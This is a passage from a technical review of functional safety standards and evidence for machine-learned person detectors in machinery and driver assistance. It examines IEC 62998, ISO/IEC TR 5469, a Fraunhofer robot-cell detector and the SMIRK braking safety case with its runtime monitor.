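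Combining sensors can reduce uncertainty. IEC (2023) illustrates this with two overlapping distributions that produce a narrower one. If the errors are independent and each reading counts in proportion to its precision, the combined standard deviation is

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If two sensors have independent errors with standard deviations of 30 and 40 mm, the combined standard deviation is 24 mm. But rain or dust can disturb both sensors at once. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same weighting gives 29 mm, barely better than the first sensor alone. The specification has a separate table for the highest class that two combined sensors can reach, but its values are not public either.

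### Scores from a test stand beside a farm

Buyers of the specification still need a way to measure detection outdoors. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* (Komesker, Meltebrink and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for autonomous farm machines. The researchers came from Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences and the sensor maker SICK. Five of the six worked for SICK, which also supplied the data.

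The test stand is outdoors next to a farm. A frame moves a sensor and a test object independently, so the object repeatedly enters and leaves the area the sensor should monitor. Every 3 milliseconds, the system records the position, speed and acceleration of both, along with the sensor's output. A fence keeps people and animals out, so if the sensor detects anything other than the test object, the cause must be weather, dust or similar influences.

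Komesker and colleagues first shift the edges of the monitored area to allow for the sensor's known delay. This matters on a fast machine, since at 25 km/h a delay of one second corresponds to almost 7 metres of travel. They also leave out data points near the edge, where the object's exact position is uncertain. They then sort the remaining points into four groups and calculate three scores:

- Reliability is the share of points inside the area at which the sensor detected the object.
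- Availability is the share of points outside the area at which the sensor correctly reported nothing.
- Usability is the share of all points at which the sensor was right.

A low reliability score means danger. A sensor with a low availability score causes unnecessary stops, which can also become dangerous because an owner tired of false alarms may bypass it.

The study demonstrates the calculation but reports no new measurements. Its main example has a reliability of 84.44%, an availability of 90.96% and a usability of 88.67%, and Komesker and colleagues state that these values are not real. They also compare two hypothetical sensors:

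| | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 99% | 87% |
| Availability | 89% | 95% |
| Usability | 94% | 91% |

They recommend sensor A for an autonomous machine and suggest that B may suit an assistance system with a human operator. That is reasonable, but the usability score is a poor basis for the choice because it depends on the share of test points inside the monitored area. The figures in the table imply that this share was half. If it were a tenth, A would score 90% and B 94% with the same sensors. A machine builder should look at the first two scores separately.

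Like many video frames of a stop sign, many data points are weak evidence about rare misses. A single measurement can contain up to 25,000 points, but at 3 milliseconds each they cover only 75 seconds. A reliability of 90% could mean that the sensor detected every entry slightly late or that it missed one entry in ten completely. To estimate a miss rate, testers would have to count entries, preferably on different days.

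Komesker and colleagues conclude that no standard specifies which score each performance level requires. Their example of such a rule is a reliability above 90% for PL c. If this allowed a sensor to miss one person in ten, and one person an hour came near the machine, the sensor would miss an average of 0.1 people an hour. ISO 13849's upper limit for PL c is 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, about 33,000 times lower. A threshold suitable for certification would have to be much stricter, or the machine would need other protection.

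They also want standard classes for rain, fog and dust, because a score means little without the test conditions. Their proposed database would let machine builders filter sensors by those conditions.

### Rules for trained algorithms

According to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the first assessments under the 2019 specification showed that manufacturers needed more guidance on algorithms. This second technical specification, part 3 of the series, distinguishes between algorithms that engineers derive from requirements and machine learning models that developers train on data. An object detector belongs to the machine learning group, while a simple threshold can belong to either, depending on how the developers set it.

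Whether or not the algorithm was trained, manufacturers must check that it does not reduce the detection capability or delay the response beyond the stated limits. For a trained model, they must also verify how the training data affect detection, and use data of sufficient quality. They have to analyse whether their tests represent the intended use. The confidence information must respect the same limits on coverage and decision probability for trained and untrained algorithms.

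Developers of an algorithm derived from requirements must follow functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, at the level the function needs. For a trained model, IEC allows them to follow systems and software engineering standards instead, such as ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. This is practical, since a neural network cannot meet all the usual development rules. But the safety argument then depends more on testing, and the rules for developing algorithms set no minimum number of tests.

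### The worst-case object for a neural network

The series describes objects by physical properties such as size, speed and reflectivity. This works well for laser scanners. A scanner that can detect a 40 mm object reflecting 5% of the light will normally detect a larger or more reflective one at the same distance, because more light returns. There are exceptions, such as shiny surfaces that deflect the beam, but a few tests at the limits still cover a great many people.

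A trained classifier has no comparable worst case. A person carrying a large white box is bigger and brighter than one without it, yet a classifier may label the whole shape as furniture. Posture, clothing and background may matter more than any physical dimension. For algorithms meant to improve dependability, IEC 62998 requires tests within the physical limits as well as at them. This helps, but the tester still has to decide which people, postures and backgrounds to include.

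Environmental tests have a similar weakness. A manufacturer can measure how much rain weakens a laser pulse and estimate the effect on other objects. But the same rain may affect how well a classifier recognizes a person in front of a hedge and not one in front of a wall. Hundreds of runs with one test object in one field would reveal little about such differences, and a model trained on images from that field might do well because it had learned the scene.

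The limits on the output carry over better to machine-learned sensors, because a required decision probability does not depend on how the sensor reaches its decision. This also lets Komesker and colleagues treat the sensor as a black box, whether or not it contains a neural network. But a detector's confidence score can serve as the decision probability only if it is calibrated for the conditions of use.

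Machine builders can rely less on the classifier. A tractor whose laser scanner stops it for every object will be safe but may stop constantly for dust and plants. The builder could add a classifier that lets the tractor continue when it detects a plant. The dangerous error would then be mistaking a person for a plant. IEC 62998 allows algorithms to filter out objects to improve availability, provided this does not cause a dangerous loss of detection.

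Suppose such a tractor meets one person in every 24 hours of operation and its stop function needs PL b. If the whole allowance of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour went to the classifier, it could mistake about one person in 4,200 for a plant. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 12,500 independent encounters with people and no such mistakes. The physical limits and weather classes can help in planning this test, but they cannot replace it.

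### From specification to full standard

IEC is turning the 2019 specification into a full international standard. It circulated the draft on 6 February 2026, and national committees could vote on it until 1 May, according to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026). Publication is forecast for 5 September 2027, and the text may still change.

The draft no longer limits its scope to cases where product standards fall short. It adds requirements on radiation and cybersecurity, and its rules on models now cover more than simulation during development. It lists part 3 among its normative references, which should give the rules for trained algorithms more authority. The draft omits the 2019 text's note that the definition of "failure" does not apply to items consisting only of software. That note had left it unclear whether a trained model supplied on its own could fail. The two tables on loss of detection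 and minimum probabilities remain, with new numbers.

IEC also submitted the draft for a parallel vote at the European standards body CENELEC, so it could become a European standard. The European Commission would still have to recognise it before it became a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Regulation.

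## A person detector for a robot cell, and the general rules for AI in functional safety

Factories usually protect people from robot arms with cages or light barriers, or run the arms well below their top speed. A light barrier cannot tell a worker from an automated guided vehicle (AGV), a driverless cart that carries goods, so the arm has to stop for both. A trained detector could stop it only for people. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a detector was developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. The researchers follow the development cycle in ISO/PAS 8800, although it was written for cars, because the machinery standards offer no comparable method for trained models.

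### From a collision to a limit on misses

The robot arm stands in the middle of a production hall. Trained workers walk around it freely, sometimes carrying things such as tool boxes, while AGVs bring goods. If the detector finds a person in the monitored area, the arm must stop. If it finds only an AGV, both machines keep working, since a collision between them would not hurt anyone. The study assumes that the AGVs have their own conventional protection against hitting people.

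The team began with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, and ISO 13849-1. This led to a top-level safety requirement, SR01: "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel." Physical safeguards can meet part of it, and software has to meet the rest. The detector must have a "sufficiently low" rate of false negatives (missed people) within the operational design domain. Kurzidem and colleagues interpret this as performance level (PL) b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour.

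The ratings behind PL b are not published, and the level seems low for a robot arm. ISO 13849-1 determines the level from the severity of the injury, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid the harm. A serious, normally irreversible injury leads to at least PL c unless the hazardous event is unlikely. PL b would suit an arm that can only bruise someone, or one that other safeguards already keep away from people. For a fast, heavy arm that workers approach all day, the same method would give PL d or e, which limit the probability of a dangerous failure to 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ an hour respectively.

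### The hall, the cameras and the software

The team based the structure of its operational design domain on PAS 1883, a British specification for automated driving. The domain covers lighting, temperature and airborne particles, as well as people, vehicles, carried objects, backgrounds, shadows and anything that may hide a person. The team left out noise and mechanical loads, and assumed that other measures deal with vibration and electromagnetic interference.

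One entry limits how fast people move:

| Movement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Walking | 1,600 mm/s |
| Arms and legs | 2,000 mm/s |
| Acceleration | 2,000 mm/s² |

The walking speed is twice the speed assumed for people near a mail robot in IEC's campus example. One of the team's guides was ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. According to Bricher and Müller (2025), who tested deep-learning methods for robot safety, the specification applies the same two speeds differently. Where no sensor measures a person's speed, it sets the assumed speed at 1.6 m/s for distances above half a metre and 2.0 m/s closer in.

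Three cameras on the ceiling record colour and depth from different angles, so that a person hidden from one may be visible to another. The team looked for situations in which common detectors struggle, then recorded more examples of those with little data. They also warn about accidental patterns in the data. If all the good examples come from daylight and all the bad ones from night, a network may learn to tell them apart by the lighting.

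The software combines a neural network that detects people and AGVs with a conventional program that detects motion. The network is a publicly available type of object detector. The motion program is a fallback for people the network misses because they are partly hidden, oddly posed or unusually dressed.

### One person in four missed

The test set has 2,520 images with 7,532 labelled people, and the detector missed 1,897 of them (25.2%). Kurzidem and colleagues counted misses because a model with a high mean average precision (mAP) can still make systematic errors. Counting misses is better than the single mAP limit in Hawkins's stop-sign example because it measures the error that can injure someone.

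The team deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were almost entirely covered, so the miss rate on a normal working day may be much lower than this figure. The study doesn't report how many different people appear in the images or how often the detector raised a false alarm.

A miss rate of 25.2% is clearly too high, so the team considered combining several images. If the arm stops as soon as the detector finds a person in any of n consecutive frames, the system fails only when it misses the person in all of them. With independent misses, the condition is

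0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵

Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is slightly too high, and nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that nine frames would satisfy the requirement only if the samples are statistically independent, which they equate with the detector having no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies.

Their own results show that it has some. The detector may fail on a worker who bends down to tie a shoe, or whose body is mostly behind a box. Both conditions last much longer than a frame. The next table shows what happens if a miss makes another miss more likely in the following frame. The first frame always has the measured miss rate, and the other probabilities are illustrative.

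| Chance of a miss after a miss | Person missed in nine frames | Frames needed to get below 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (independent) | 1 in 250,000 | 9 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 16 |
| 90% | 1 in 9 | 98 |
| 99% | 1 in 4 | 1,010 |

At ten frames a second, 98 frames last almost ten seconds, and a worker could walk about 16 metres in that time. The team could have measured how long misses last by tracking each person through the recordings.

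### Frames, hours and false alarms

The nine-frame calculation also compares a probability with an hourly rate. The result, 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, is the chance of missing one person throughout one sequence, while PL b limits dangerous failures per hour. The two are directly comparable only if one person an hour approaches the arm. At three approaches an hour, the rate would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, above the limit. If misses were independent, 11 frames would be enough to meet the limit even at ten approaches an hour. Without independence, busy cells need much better evidence about misses that persist across frames.

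Waiting for more frames also takes time. ISO/TS 15066 gives the distance at which a robot must react as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot reacts, S_r is how far the robot moves in that time and S_s is its stopping distance. C allows for a person reaching into the monitored area before the sensor responds. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. For a person walking at 1,600 mm/s, nine frames add as much as 1.44 metres to S_h at ten frames a second, or 0.48 metres at 30 frames a second. The Fraunhofer study gives no frame rate, so a reader cannot tell how much room the cell would need.

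Bricher and Müller measured such delays in a similar experiment. Their neural networks located people and individual body parts so that a robot could slow down when someone came close. This shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology, but they say the system is neither certified nor ready for use. To find the longest delay, they flashed a light bulb and timed the robot's response, testing each algorithm for five minutes. A safety case would have to allow for rarer, longer delays that such a short test would probably miss.

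Combining frames in this way also increases false alarms, because a single false detection stops the arm. At ten frames a second, a false detection in one frame in a thousand would cause 36 stops an hour if the errors were scattered. Requiring two or three detections before stopping the arm would avoid many of these stops but miss more people. The study would need a false alarm rate to show that its detector is more productive than a light barrier.

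### Shoelaces, boxes and protective suits

Kurzidem and colleagues sort the dangerous situations they found into three groups.

| Problem | Example | Possible remedies | Choice so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something hides the person | A worker carries a large box | More cameras, or models that find joints or body parts | Three cameras |
| Unusual pose | A worker crouches or lies on the floor | Pose estimation or more varied training images | Conventional motion detection |
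| Unexpected appearance | A worker wears a fire protection suit | Training images with unusual clothing, or methods for adapting a model to new conditions | None stated |

Three cameras should help with the box, because they view the worker from different sides. If misses were independent between cameras, all three would miss a person only 1.6% of the time. Extra cameras help less with a worker in a fire protection suit, who looks unfamiliar from every angle.

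Motion detection has a more awkward limitation, because AGVs move too. Stopping the arm for every movement would remove the advantage the cell was meant to gain. But if the software ignores movement wherever the network reports an AGV, it may also ignore a worker whom the network has mistaken for one. Motion detection may also miss someone who hardly moves, such as a worker crouching to tie a shoe. It would be safer to keep the arm stopped after any unexplained movement until the cameras detect a person leaving. The study leaves such measures and their testing to a further round of development.

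The same institute, Fraunhofer IKS, has also developed a runtime monitor that looks for body parts as well as whole people, which is meant to find workers who are mostly hidden. Like the extra cameras, it addresses a specific weakness, so developers would have to test it on the people the main detector misses. A good average result would not be enough if both missed a person in a fire suit.

### Can developers set the requirement at the start?

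Kurzidem and colleagues argue that developers cannot derive definite safety requirements for a model's performance at the outset. Developers start without a full specification of a person and discover many difficult cases only by testing. The team therefore recommends improving the specification in rounds. If no remedy works, developers have to renegotiate the requirement with the people responsible for the whole system.

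This is convincing for a miss rate per image, because a suitable limit depends on the number of cameras, the frame rate and how long misses last, none of which the developers know at first. But they can set a limit much earlier on how often the detector misses a person approaching the arm. If the detector may use the whole PL b allowance and ten people an hour come near the arm, it may report at most one person in a million too late or not at all. The developers can later change the cameras or the software without changing that limit, though they may have to revise it if more people use the hall than expected.

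Keeping this limit fixed also stops a team from adjusting the requirement after a poor result. Renegotiating is reasonable if it leads to a slower arm or an additional barrier, but the team should not simply allow the detector to miss more people.

Because tests will always be limited, Kurzidem and colleagues want to support them with evidence about general properties such as robustness. In one example, image noise with an L1 norm below 0.001 must not cause more than 0.01% new errors. The L1 norm is normally the sum of the sizes of all changes to the pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the smallest change to one pixel of an 8-bit image is 1/255 (about 0.004), so any noise would exceed the limit and the requirement would never apply. The developers may mean an average per pixel, but they would have to say so. They would also need a larger test set, because one new miss among 7,532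 people already exceeds 0.01%.

A student project in Sweden, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), ran into related problems. The students trained a network to recognise workers authorised to enter a dangerous area, and applied ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1 and the automotive specification. Their best version reached 97% accuracy with a small group of people in a fixed setting. That figure counts both refusing an authorised worker and admitting an unauthorised one as errors, but only the second is dangerous.

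They conclude that the machinery standards assume deterministic behaviour, which a trained model lacks. However, a network with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same image, so a test of that image is repeatable. The difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict its output for a slightly different image.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) gives rules for AI in any industry. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions.

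TR 5469 classifies each use of AI on two scales. One of them, the usage level, describes how much the AI affects safety. The definitions below follow ISO/IEC's 2023 final draft, and the examples apply them to a robot cell.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | The detector decides whether the arm stops |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network helps diagnose a dirty camera |
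| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps write the program that stops the arm |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps write a program that displays safety data |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network plans AGV routes so that fewer workers come near the arm |
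| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer inspects finished parts |

The technology class describes whether developers have suitable methods for making the AI safe. In Class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods for achieving the properties the system needs. In Class III, they cannot identify a sufficient set of methods.

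ISO/IEC combines the two scales into a qualitative overview of the risk. Developers can use the familiar methods for Class I at any usage level, and they need additional measures suited to AI for Class II. Class III is most problematic at level A1, because the AI's decision directly affects whether someone gets hurt and no accepted methods can show that the AI is safe enough. At level D, Class III technology needs little more than proof that it is properly separated from the safety function.

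The Fraunhofer detector belongs at level A1 because it decides whether the arm stops. It cannot be Class I, since the model has no complete specification and nobody can usefully review its weights. Choosing between Classes II and III is harder, but on the current evidence the detector is Class III. Kurzidem and colleagues name useful properties and remedies, which supports Class II, but they have not yet shown that the remedies work, and they write that the methods and tools for attaining safe AI are currently unclear. The detector could move to Class II if the developers found methods that reliably limit lasting misses.

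A factory could lower the usage level by keeping a laser scanner as the safety function and using the detector only to slow the arm before a worker reaches the scanner's zone. If the cell is safe without the detector, this use would be level C, because the detector would only reduce how often the scanner has to act. But the scanner would still stop the arm for every AGV. The factory could avoid those stops by letting the detector override the scanner when it recognizes an AGV, but that would put the detector back at level A1.

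### Uncertainty, robustness and supervision

Under TR 5469, developers who cannot show directly that AI complies with existing standards divide its realisation into three stages: acquiring data, building a model from the data and using the model to produce outputs. They choose the necessary properties for each stage. In the robot cell, the first stage would include filming workers in protective suits, and the last would include the time it takes to stop the arm.

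On uncertainty, ISO/IEC warns that a model is only as good as the information used to build it. If common cases dominate the data, training can steer the model away from behaviour that is rare but still occurs. Upright, walking people dominate most image collections, which would explain why the detector missed crouching workers. ISO/IEC also warns against models that keep learning in use, because their behaviour gradually drifts from what the developers tested.

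TR 5469 includes robust learning and redundant or diverse models among its countermeasures. It also covers ways to detect when a system should switch away from the AI, and supervision functions that keep the system's behaviour within safe limits. In the robot cell, a conventional controller could stop the arm if the cameras stopped sending images or the hall became too dark. It could also cap the arm's speed at all times. The cap would reduce the harm if the detector missed a worker, even when the light was good and every other check passed.

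These measures are options for developers to consider. TR 5469 sets no permitted miss rate and no minimum amount of test data, so two companies could both follow it and reach very different levels of safety.

### From advice to requirements

Kurzidem and colleagues call the planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, the most promising of the coming standards. It has three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the requirements part covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. It is to set requirements on the properties, risk factors and methods that TR 5469 describes, and also on techniques and architectures. Developers would use it together with the functional safety standards for their industry.

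The other parts would not add requirements. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes part 2 as guidance on the same subjects, and part 3 as examples and a discussion of how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, which should help because many of the disputes involve both fields.

For the robot cell, the main change under TS 22440 would be that an assessor could demand that the maker show how it met the requirements. Under TR 5469, the maker can read about redundancy or supervision and decide that it has done enough. TS 22440 would be voluntary by itself, but the draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on it for the second AI technology class, so it would be hard to avoid for trained models in that class.

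The series is still in development. ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project on 6 May 2024, as recorded in its *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 3 has reached committee draft, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The published scopes do not mention numerical limits for error rates, so makers will probably have to keep deriving their own.

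### Has anyone certified such a detector?

The Czech company Invanta says in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its AI camera sensor, NeuraSafe, is certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. Invanta calls it the first certified camera sensor of its kind. The product does much the same job as the Fraunhofer detector. According to the Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník, it can slow a robot when someone enters an outer zone, stop it when they enter an inner one, and distinguish people from materials and vehicles.

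The weekly attributes the certificate to "TÜV", a name shared by several companies. Neither the weekly nor Invanta gives a certificate number or explains which parts of the product the assessors examined. A SIL 1 certificate could cover the camera's electronics and ordinary software without covering how often the trained network misses a person. Without the certifier's own record, Invanta's announcement does not show that an assessor has accepted that miss rate.

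Certificates for other sensors show what such a record can contain. TÜV IT, the Italian TÜV company, lists these details for a radar sensor system made by Leuze:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Failure rate for the stop and restart signals | 5.14 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, or 6.14 × 10⁻⁹ with a certain network connection |
| Levels | PL d and SIL 2 |
| Performance class under IEC TS 62998-1 | D |
| Condition | Customers must follow the instructions on position, installation and settings |

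The failure rate covers the system's ability to send the signal, while the performance class covers detection. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ an hour is one failure in about 22,000 years, but this does not mean that the radar overlooks only one person in that time. A certificate for a trained detector would need an entry equivalent to the performance class, with the conditions under which the assessor tested the detector.

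Sonair's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) also defines the safety function of an ultrasonic sensor. The sensor must detect people, body parts or hazardous objects larger than its stated detection capability in a protective zone, and bring the machine to a safe state or keep it there. The device is certified as "SIL 2 Capable", so it can form part of a SIL 2 function. The limit on object size is clear for ultrasound, but a certificate for a neural network would also have to cover posture and clothing.

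Buyers should be equally careful with the word "certifiable". LUIS Technology's *Safe AI made possible* advertises an AI camera for commercial vehicles and mobile machines with a "certifiable architecture" under ISO 26262, but names no certificate. A safety controller monitors the video and the AI's operation in real time, which can reveal a frozen image or a stopped program. It is much harder to catch a network that runs without faults but overlooks a crouching worker, and the product description gives no rate for such misses.

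A maker that wants to sell a detector like Fraunhofer's as a protective device will probably need an outside assessment under the EU's Machinery Regulation. To be useful to the buyer, the certificate should identify the exact version of the network and the permitted miss rate per approach. It should also state which clothing, poses and lighting the assessor accepted, and whether the maker may retrain the model without a new assessment.

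## Pedestrian emergency braking: a public safety case and its monitor

Makers of certified detectors rarely publish the evidence behind the certificate. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), however, published a complete safety case for the trained parts of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. They released it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with SMIRK's code and 185 GB of images. The team, from the Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and four engineering firms, believes this is the first complete and open safety case for a trained component in a driver assistance system.

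SMIRK also has a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the car should rely on the detector. The published results are detailed enough to calculate how many pedestrians the system misses because of the monitor.

### How the system decides to brake

The car has a radar and one forward-facing camera, and brakes in five steps:

1. The radar finds an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision.
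2. If this is below four seconds, the detector, a small YOLOv5 network, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, the monitor checks whether the detection resembles the training data.
4. Fixed rules exclude the impossible, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. The car brakes with full force.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: the system could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something harmless. Either could be fatal, but the driver can still brake in the first case and has no chance to counteract the second. They designed the monitor to prevent the second hazard.

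The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Together they produce 34 documents, and each stage ends with an argument that links claims to evidence. For example, the claim that SMIRK's detector meets its requirements rests on test results and a record showing that the testers were independent. Engineers from one firm led the verification and had no part in developing the network.

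### Requirements by distance

The main requirements for the detector and monitor together are:

- Within 80 metres, they must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%.
- Within 50 metres, they may miss at most 7%.
- Within 80 metres, they may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images.
- Within 80 metres, 99% of all sequences of five consecutive images may contain no more than one miss. At ten images a second, each sequence lasts half a second.

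The last requirement improves on the robot cell and stop-sign detector cases because it addresses misses that persist. It is still fairly weak, because a system could meet it even if one pedestrian in 100 was never detected, as long as it found the other 99 reliably.

The 93% limit is an example value from AMLAS, and Borg and colleagues adapted most of the other limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection. None of them is based on a tolerable number of deaths or collisions, so an assessor who knew that the system met them all still wouldn't know how often the car would hit someone.

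SMIRK must also work "in all situations" within its operational design domain, which no tester can check directly. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching each performance requirement to a list of stated conditions. Its list for car cameras has 22 sources of degradation, such as scratched lenses and extreme temperatures, sorted into five groups. Combining conditions only within each group gives 252 situations, but combining them across groups would give about 81 million, so developers would still have to choose which ones matter.

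### Eight people on an empty road

SMIRK operates on a simulated single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The simulator has eight human figures, and Borg and colleagues recorded each one in 616 scenarios with different speeds, distances and directions. They also recorded simple shapes, for which the car should not brake.

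| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Keeping each pedestrian figure in only one set is a good precaution, because the detector cannot pass by recognising someone from training. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people, so they provide only three independent observations of how the system copes with people it has not seen. Even if the detector missed none of them, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 63% of new figures, since (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05.

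### How the monitor works

The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Borg and colleagues trained it on the development images. It learned to rebuild what it saw there, so it should do worse on anything unfamiliar. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. For each detection, the monitor works as follows:

1. The software cuts out the detector's box and stretches it to the average proportions of a pedestrian.
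2. The first half of the autoencoder compresses this patch to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original size.
3. The second half rebuilds the patch from those numbers.
4. The software calculates the mean squared error between the two patches.
5. If the error exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection and the car does not brake.

The error is

e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a pixel value in the original patch, x′ᵢ is the rebuilt value and n is the number of values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the full range.

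The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background hid the difference between a pedestrian and a cone. The final version processes only the patch and ignores objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders.

Once the monitor has rejected an object, the system ignores it permanently. This makes a wrong rejection much more serious, because a pedestrian rejected for looking unfamiliar in the first image is ignored even if later images show a recognisable person.

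### What the monitor costs

The table gives the results on the verification data.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

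The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images, including a few without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score only 96.3% in the first row.

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The monitor solved this problem by rejecting every shape that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. These shapes made up about half of the 330 false detections within 80 metres. Most of the others were badly placed boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been right.

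In return, the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The monitor caused 94% of these misses by rejecting people the detector had found. It wrongly rejected nobody beyond 50 metres, so all the added misses were people closest to the car.

The fourth row shows a conflict in the safety case. The written requirement allows repeated misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences contained repeated misses, so SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit in the written requirement. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

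The average also hides a high miss rate for one pedestrian figure, the construction worker. He is the only adult man in the verification data, and men account for 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses. The three figures went through the same scenarios, so each should appear in roughly 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. On that basis, the system missed the worker in almost 9% of his images, above the 7% limit. The likely reason is his clothing, since the autoencoder had seen only people in casual and business clothes.

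Borg and colleagues examined children separately, as the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of only 0.81% within 50 metres. The internal test did not reveal the problem with the worker either. That test used two figures, and the monitor added only 20 misses within 50 metres. Road workers are an obvious group to check under ISO 21448's rule on risk to specific road users.

### Complete test drives and the limits of the simulator

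The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions, such as a child at medium distance. The car braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car also passed 13 scenarios with shapes, and the team repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

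These drives do not settle the question about the construction worker. He appeared in four scenarios, or eight drives counting repeats. If each drive had a 9% chance of a wrong rejection, the car would still pass all eight nearly half the time.

Borg and colleagues describe other limits and say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated road contains only what someone adds to it, so the data contained few examples of things that are not pedestrians. All human figures have the same radar signature, and all shapes share a simpler one. The detector does worse on people who are only partly in view. Some of the same researchers found in earlier work that similar tests in two simulators can give considerably different results.

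The SMIRK team argues that its evidence is sufficient to show that the trained component is safe in its restricted domain. The 3% limit and the results for the worker weaken that conclusion, even inside the simulator. But outsiders can find both problems only because the team published its requirements and results in detail, which is a strong argument for public safety cases.

### What the documents require during operation

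The AMLAS guidance has the most specific rules on runtime monitoring. The system must watch the model's outputs and internal states for errors and check that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If a detector is meant only for daylight, for example, the car should measure the light and hand over to the driver when it gets too dark. Developers must record predictable errors in a log and design a safe response to them. AMLAS does not limit how often a monitor may be wrong.

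Its model argument includes a claim that monitoring will identify "any behaviour that could result in violation of a safety requirement". SMIRK's safety case cites its monitor as support for this claim. But the monitor examines only detections, so it cannot detect a pedestrian the detector has missed. It can prevent false alarms, but it can also add misses by rejecting correct detections.

When SMIRK rejects a detection, it leaves the driving to the human. This is defensible in an assistance system, although the driver gets no warning. In a driverless car, ignoring an unfamiliar object would be dangerous, and slowing down would usually be better.

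The two automotive documents are broader. Under ISO 21448, the carmaker plans a field-monitoring process before release, then uses it to find and evaluate hazards that appear on the road. The ISO/PAS 8800 clause on measures during operation covers continued assurance of the AI system and its approval after changes such as retraining. Neither document sets a miss rate for a runtime monitor.

ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, links monitoring to the argument through safety performance indicators, which are measurements attached to particular claims. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The maker then has to find the cause and correct it, for example by changing the training data or the operating procedures. The maker can also use indicators to test assumptions, such as how often the car encounters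 pedestrians.

### One image or a whole fleet

A runtime monitor and a safety performance indicator answer different questions.

| | Runtime monitor | Fleet indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the car trust this output? | Is the claimed error rate still true? |
| Time to react | A fraction of a second | Days to months |
| Response | Brake, slow down or hand over | Investigate, retrain or restrict use |
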